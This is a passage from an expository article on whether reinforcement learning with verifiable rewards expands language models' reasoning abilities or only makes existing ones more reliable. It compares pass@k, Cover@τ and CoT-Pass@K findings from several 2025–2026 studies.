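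Researchers usually study this question by comparing pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, before and after training. Pass@1 measures how reliable a model is, while pass@k with k in the hundreds measures roughly how many problems it can solve at all. The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose model A solves 80 of 100 problems in 5% of attempts each, model B solves 50 of them in 80% of attempts each, and neither ever solves the rest. Model B has the higher pass@1, 40% to 4%, but with hundreds of attempts per problem model A scores about 80% and model B about 50%.

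| | Pass@1 | Pass@20 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4% | 51% | 80% |
| Model B | 40% | 50% | 50% |

B is better for a user who wants one answer. A team planning more training might prefer A, because training could reinforce its successes on 80 problems instead of 50. If training turned A into B, the model would become ten times as accurate but could no longer solve 30 of the problems it could solve before.

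### More reliable on fewer problems

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models by comparing models trained with pass/fail rewards to their *base models*, the same models before that training. The mathematics models were Llama-3.1-8B and versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters. On six benchmarks, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. DAPO's 32-billion-parameter model was well ahead with one attempt on the 2024 AIME, but its base model also overtook it with more attempts.

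The trained models also solved few problems that their base models had not. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 new problems from the same collection:

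| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On new problems, most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps and most of the loss in pass@256 came later, so the loss may come partly from training too long on the same 2,000 problems. The loss also depends on the algorithm, since three of the six that Yue and colleagues compared kept pass@256 on new problems at 69.2% to 69.7%, level with the base model. None of the six clearly raised it. These results support the claim that training added few abilities more strongly than the claim that it must remove some.

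By contrast, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a distilled model that learned from R1's solutions, outperformed its base model at every k. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) made a more controlled comparison by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems with either supervised fine-tuning or DAPO. With 256 attempts, the fine-tuned model solved at least as many problems as the base model on all six benchmarks, while the DAPO model solved fewer on four. On Minerva, the DAPO model led with one attempt, 40.8% to 36.0%, but with 256 attempts the fine-tuned model reached 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and the DAPO model 55.2%.

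### Longer training on more varied tasks

One reply is that these experiments were too short and too narrow for a model to discover anything new. ProRL therefore trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for much longer and on more varied tasks. It combined GRPO with DAPO's changes and a penalty for moving away from a reference model, and it periodically replaced the reference model so that the policy could keep changing. ProRL reported that this training expanded what the model could solve.

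Wu, Xuan and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, then checked this question by question. They gave each model between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at each of 3,404 questions. The second version of the ProRL model solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics, but it failed 175 that the base model had solved. On a puzzle about counting legs, the first version scored 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the base model. With 1,024 attempts, it scored 30% and the base model scored 40%.

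Some turnover is due to chance, because a model that solves a question very rarely may succeed in one test and fail in the next. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain 48 gains and 175 losses. It could explain the result for a 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 model, which gained 16 questions and lost 23.

By this measure, ProRL added some abilities but lost more. However, the measure sets a high bar for counting an ability as new. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%. Wu, Xuan and colleagues count this as preserving an ability, because both models solved every question within 2,048 attempts. A question that the base model solves once in 8,192 attempts also counts as already solvable. At 16 attempts per visit, training would need an average of 512 visits to that question to produce one pass.

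### Correct answers reached by luck

Another objection is that guessing raises scores when k is large. A program that picked whole numbers from 0 to 999 at random would solve 64% of AIME problems within 1,024 attempts and more than 99.9% within 8,192. When Wu, Xuan and colleagues allowed 8,192 attempts on the 2024 AIME, ProRL's base model solved 93.3% of the problems and the first ProRL model 83.3%, so random guessing would have scored higher than both. They also found that training made final answers less varied on every mathematics benchmark where they measured this. A trained model may therefore stop solving some problems at large k simply because it guesses fewer different answers.

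Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, propose a measure that requires some reliability. Cover@τ is the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of this measure:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) × Cover@τ dτ

Pass@256 puts 95% of its weight on values of τ below 1.2%, so it hardly distinguishes a problem that a model solves in a tenth of its attempts from one it solves nearly every time. On five mathematical tasks whose test problems differed from the training problems, the share of problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved in at least 20% of its attempts rose from 14.9% to 22.7% after training with GRPO. But a problem whose success rate rises from 5% to 30% counts towards that increase, so Cover@τ can't show whether the ability is new.

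Limiting k, the number of attempts, has a similar drawback. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) limits k to 32 to avoid rewarding flawed reasoning. With that limit, Codex would fail all 32 attempts at the cipher about 85% of the time, and so appear unable to solve it.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and checked solutions by hand. On 25 GSM8K problems, the base model got the right answer in fewer than 5% of its attempts, but for 24 of them it wrote at least one solution with correct reasoning. After removing AIME problems that were easy to guess, they found at least one such solution for five of the six problems they could judge. These small samples suggest that luck doesn't explain most of the base models' rare successes.

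Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They used a measure called CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. They compared DAPO's 32-billion-parameter model with its base model, using an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model to check each solution several times. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the base model caught up when measured by ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every k up to 1,024. The difference was smaller on MATH-500, and training brought no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

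Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for answers can improve reasoning. Faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer is like a false positive, and training can still work despite it, as it can when a check makes random errors. Correct reasoning becomes more common if it leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does. But if no attempt uses correct reasoning, there is none to reinforce. This explains how training makes an existing ability more reliable, but it doesn't show that training creates a new one.

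The AIME result depends on the model that checked the reasoning, which might reject a base model's solutions because they skip steps. Wen and colleagues inspected by hand some problems where the two measures differed, and they agreed with the rejections. Their finding conflicts with Yue and colleagues' claim that the base model's range is wider. It conflicts less with Yue and colleagues' hand checks, which covered a smaller model and tested only whether it had any correct solutions.

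In an earlier version of their paper, Wen and colleagues (2025) also tracked training questions that the base model had failed in all 64 attempts. Accuracy on these questions rose during training, faster than the share of correct answers with correct reasoning. However, a model with a 2% chance of solving a question on each attempt will fail all 64 attempts about 27% of the time, so the base model may already have been able to solve many of these questions.

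### The conflict over programming

Guessing is a poor explanation for programming results, because a random program almost never passes a set of tests. The findings on programming still conflict. Yue and colleagues tested coding models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competition programming problems, and saw the same pattern as in mathematics. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B stayed ahead of its base model with up to 1,024 attempts on most of the benchmark's six versions. Skywork-OR1 also stayed ahead on the latest version, and only medium and hard problems contributed to its lead when the models had many attempts.

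The models were trained differently, so both results can be right. If they are, pass/fail training teaches a model to solve new problems in some cases but not in general. Wu, Xuan and colleagues report that after training, Skywork-OR1-7B could solve 24 questions outside mathematics that it couldn't solve before, but could no longer solve 52 others. These questions cover facts and puzzles as well as programming, so the model may have improved on one kind of task and got worse on another.

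### Successes that don't become reliable

Both sides of the pass@k dispute accept that training can make rare successes common. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, found many problems where this doesn't happen. They trained three small models on mathematics, three times each, and examined the problems that each model had initially solved in fewer than 10% of attempts. They called a problem unlearnable if the model solved it at least once during training but still solved it in fewer than 10% of attempts afterwards.

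| Model | Learned | Had passes but not learned | Never passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.6% | 30.2% | 23.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 31.6% | 21.9% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.2% | 16.7% | 47.2% |

The remaining problems gave different results in different runs.

A shortage of passes didn't explain the gap between learnable and unlearnable problems. The gap remained when the researchers reused earlier passes so that each problem had one pass for every seven failures. Training Qwen2.5-0.5B only on the unlearnable problems, with 64 attempts each, didn't help much. Neither did raising the limit on probability increases, removing the penalty for moving away from the starting model, or fine-tuning on correct solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model.

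Chen, He and Zhao then compared the problems' gradients. A problem's gradient is the change to the model's parameters that would make its correct attempts more likely. Two gradients have a cosine similarity of 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. When the similarity is high, training on one problem should help the model solve the other. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, easy problems had similarities above 0.7 with one another. Unlearnable problems had much lower similarities with easy problems, learnable problems and even other unlearnable ones, so training on the other problems did little to help the model solve them.

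Near-copies didn't help either. One problem asked for the positive integer x for which x(x + 1)(x + 2)(x + 3) + 1 = 379². GPT-5 wrote new versions that changed little except the numbers, such as replacing 379 with 991, but the gradient similarity was only 0.30.

Chen, He and Zhao conclude that the model represents unlearnable problems poorly and that reinforcement learning can't easily fix this. Lucky passes may be part of the explanation, since GPT-5-mini rated the reasoning behind correct answers much lower for these problems than for others, and that reasoning didn't improve during training. An extra stage of pretraining raised gradient similarity on hard problems for a Llama model, but the researchers didn't test whether the model could then learn to solve them through reinforcement learning.

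This limits what reward design can achieve. Partial credit and hints can produce a first pass, but on these problems passes weren't enough. If lucky passes are the cause, a reward for sound reasoning might still help, but the study didn't test one. Fine-tuning on correct solutions also failed, which suggests that the reward was not the only obstacle, at least for the smallest model.

### New skills and new combinations

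A model can also gain an ability by combining skills it already has. Chen, He and Zhao cite work by Yuan and colleagues in which models acquired individual skills through supervised fine-tuning and learned to combine them through reinforcement learning. For the cipher, a model might already be able to split a string into groups and to move a letter, but almost never combine the two correctly.

This partly removes the distinction between new abilities and greater reliability. In Huang, Wen and colleagues' example of a 45-step task, raising the success rate per step from 80% to 95% would raise pass@256 from about 1% to almost 100%. The model would appear to have gained a new ability when measured by pass@k, although it had only become more reliable at each step. DELTA's jump from zero to nearly 100% and the star graphs that became solvable after practice on smaller ones may be examples of this.

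A model that can solve the parts of a problem may still fail to solve the whole, though. Chen, He and Zhao also had GPT-5 divide the unlearnable problems into subproblems. The models learned the subproblems well, but this hardly helped them solve the original problems.

The largest models in these comparisons have 32 billion parameters, and most are much smaller, so the results may not hold for the longer training runs of today's leading models. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses pass@k to find problems near or beyond the limit of what a model can solve. A teacher guides the model on those problems, and reinforcement learning then makes the new reasoning more reliable. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Because a teacher introduced the new reasoning, the result fits Yue and colleagues' finding on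 distillation and doesn't show that pass/fail rewards alone could have produced the same gains.
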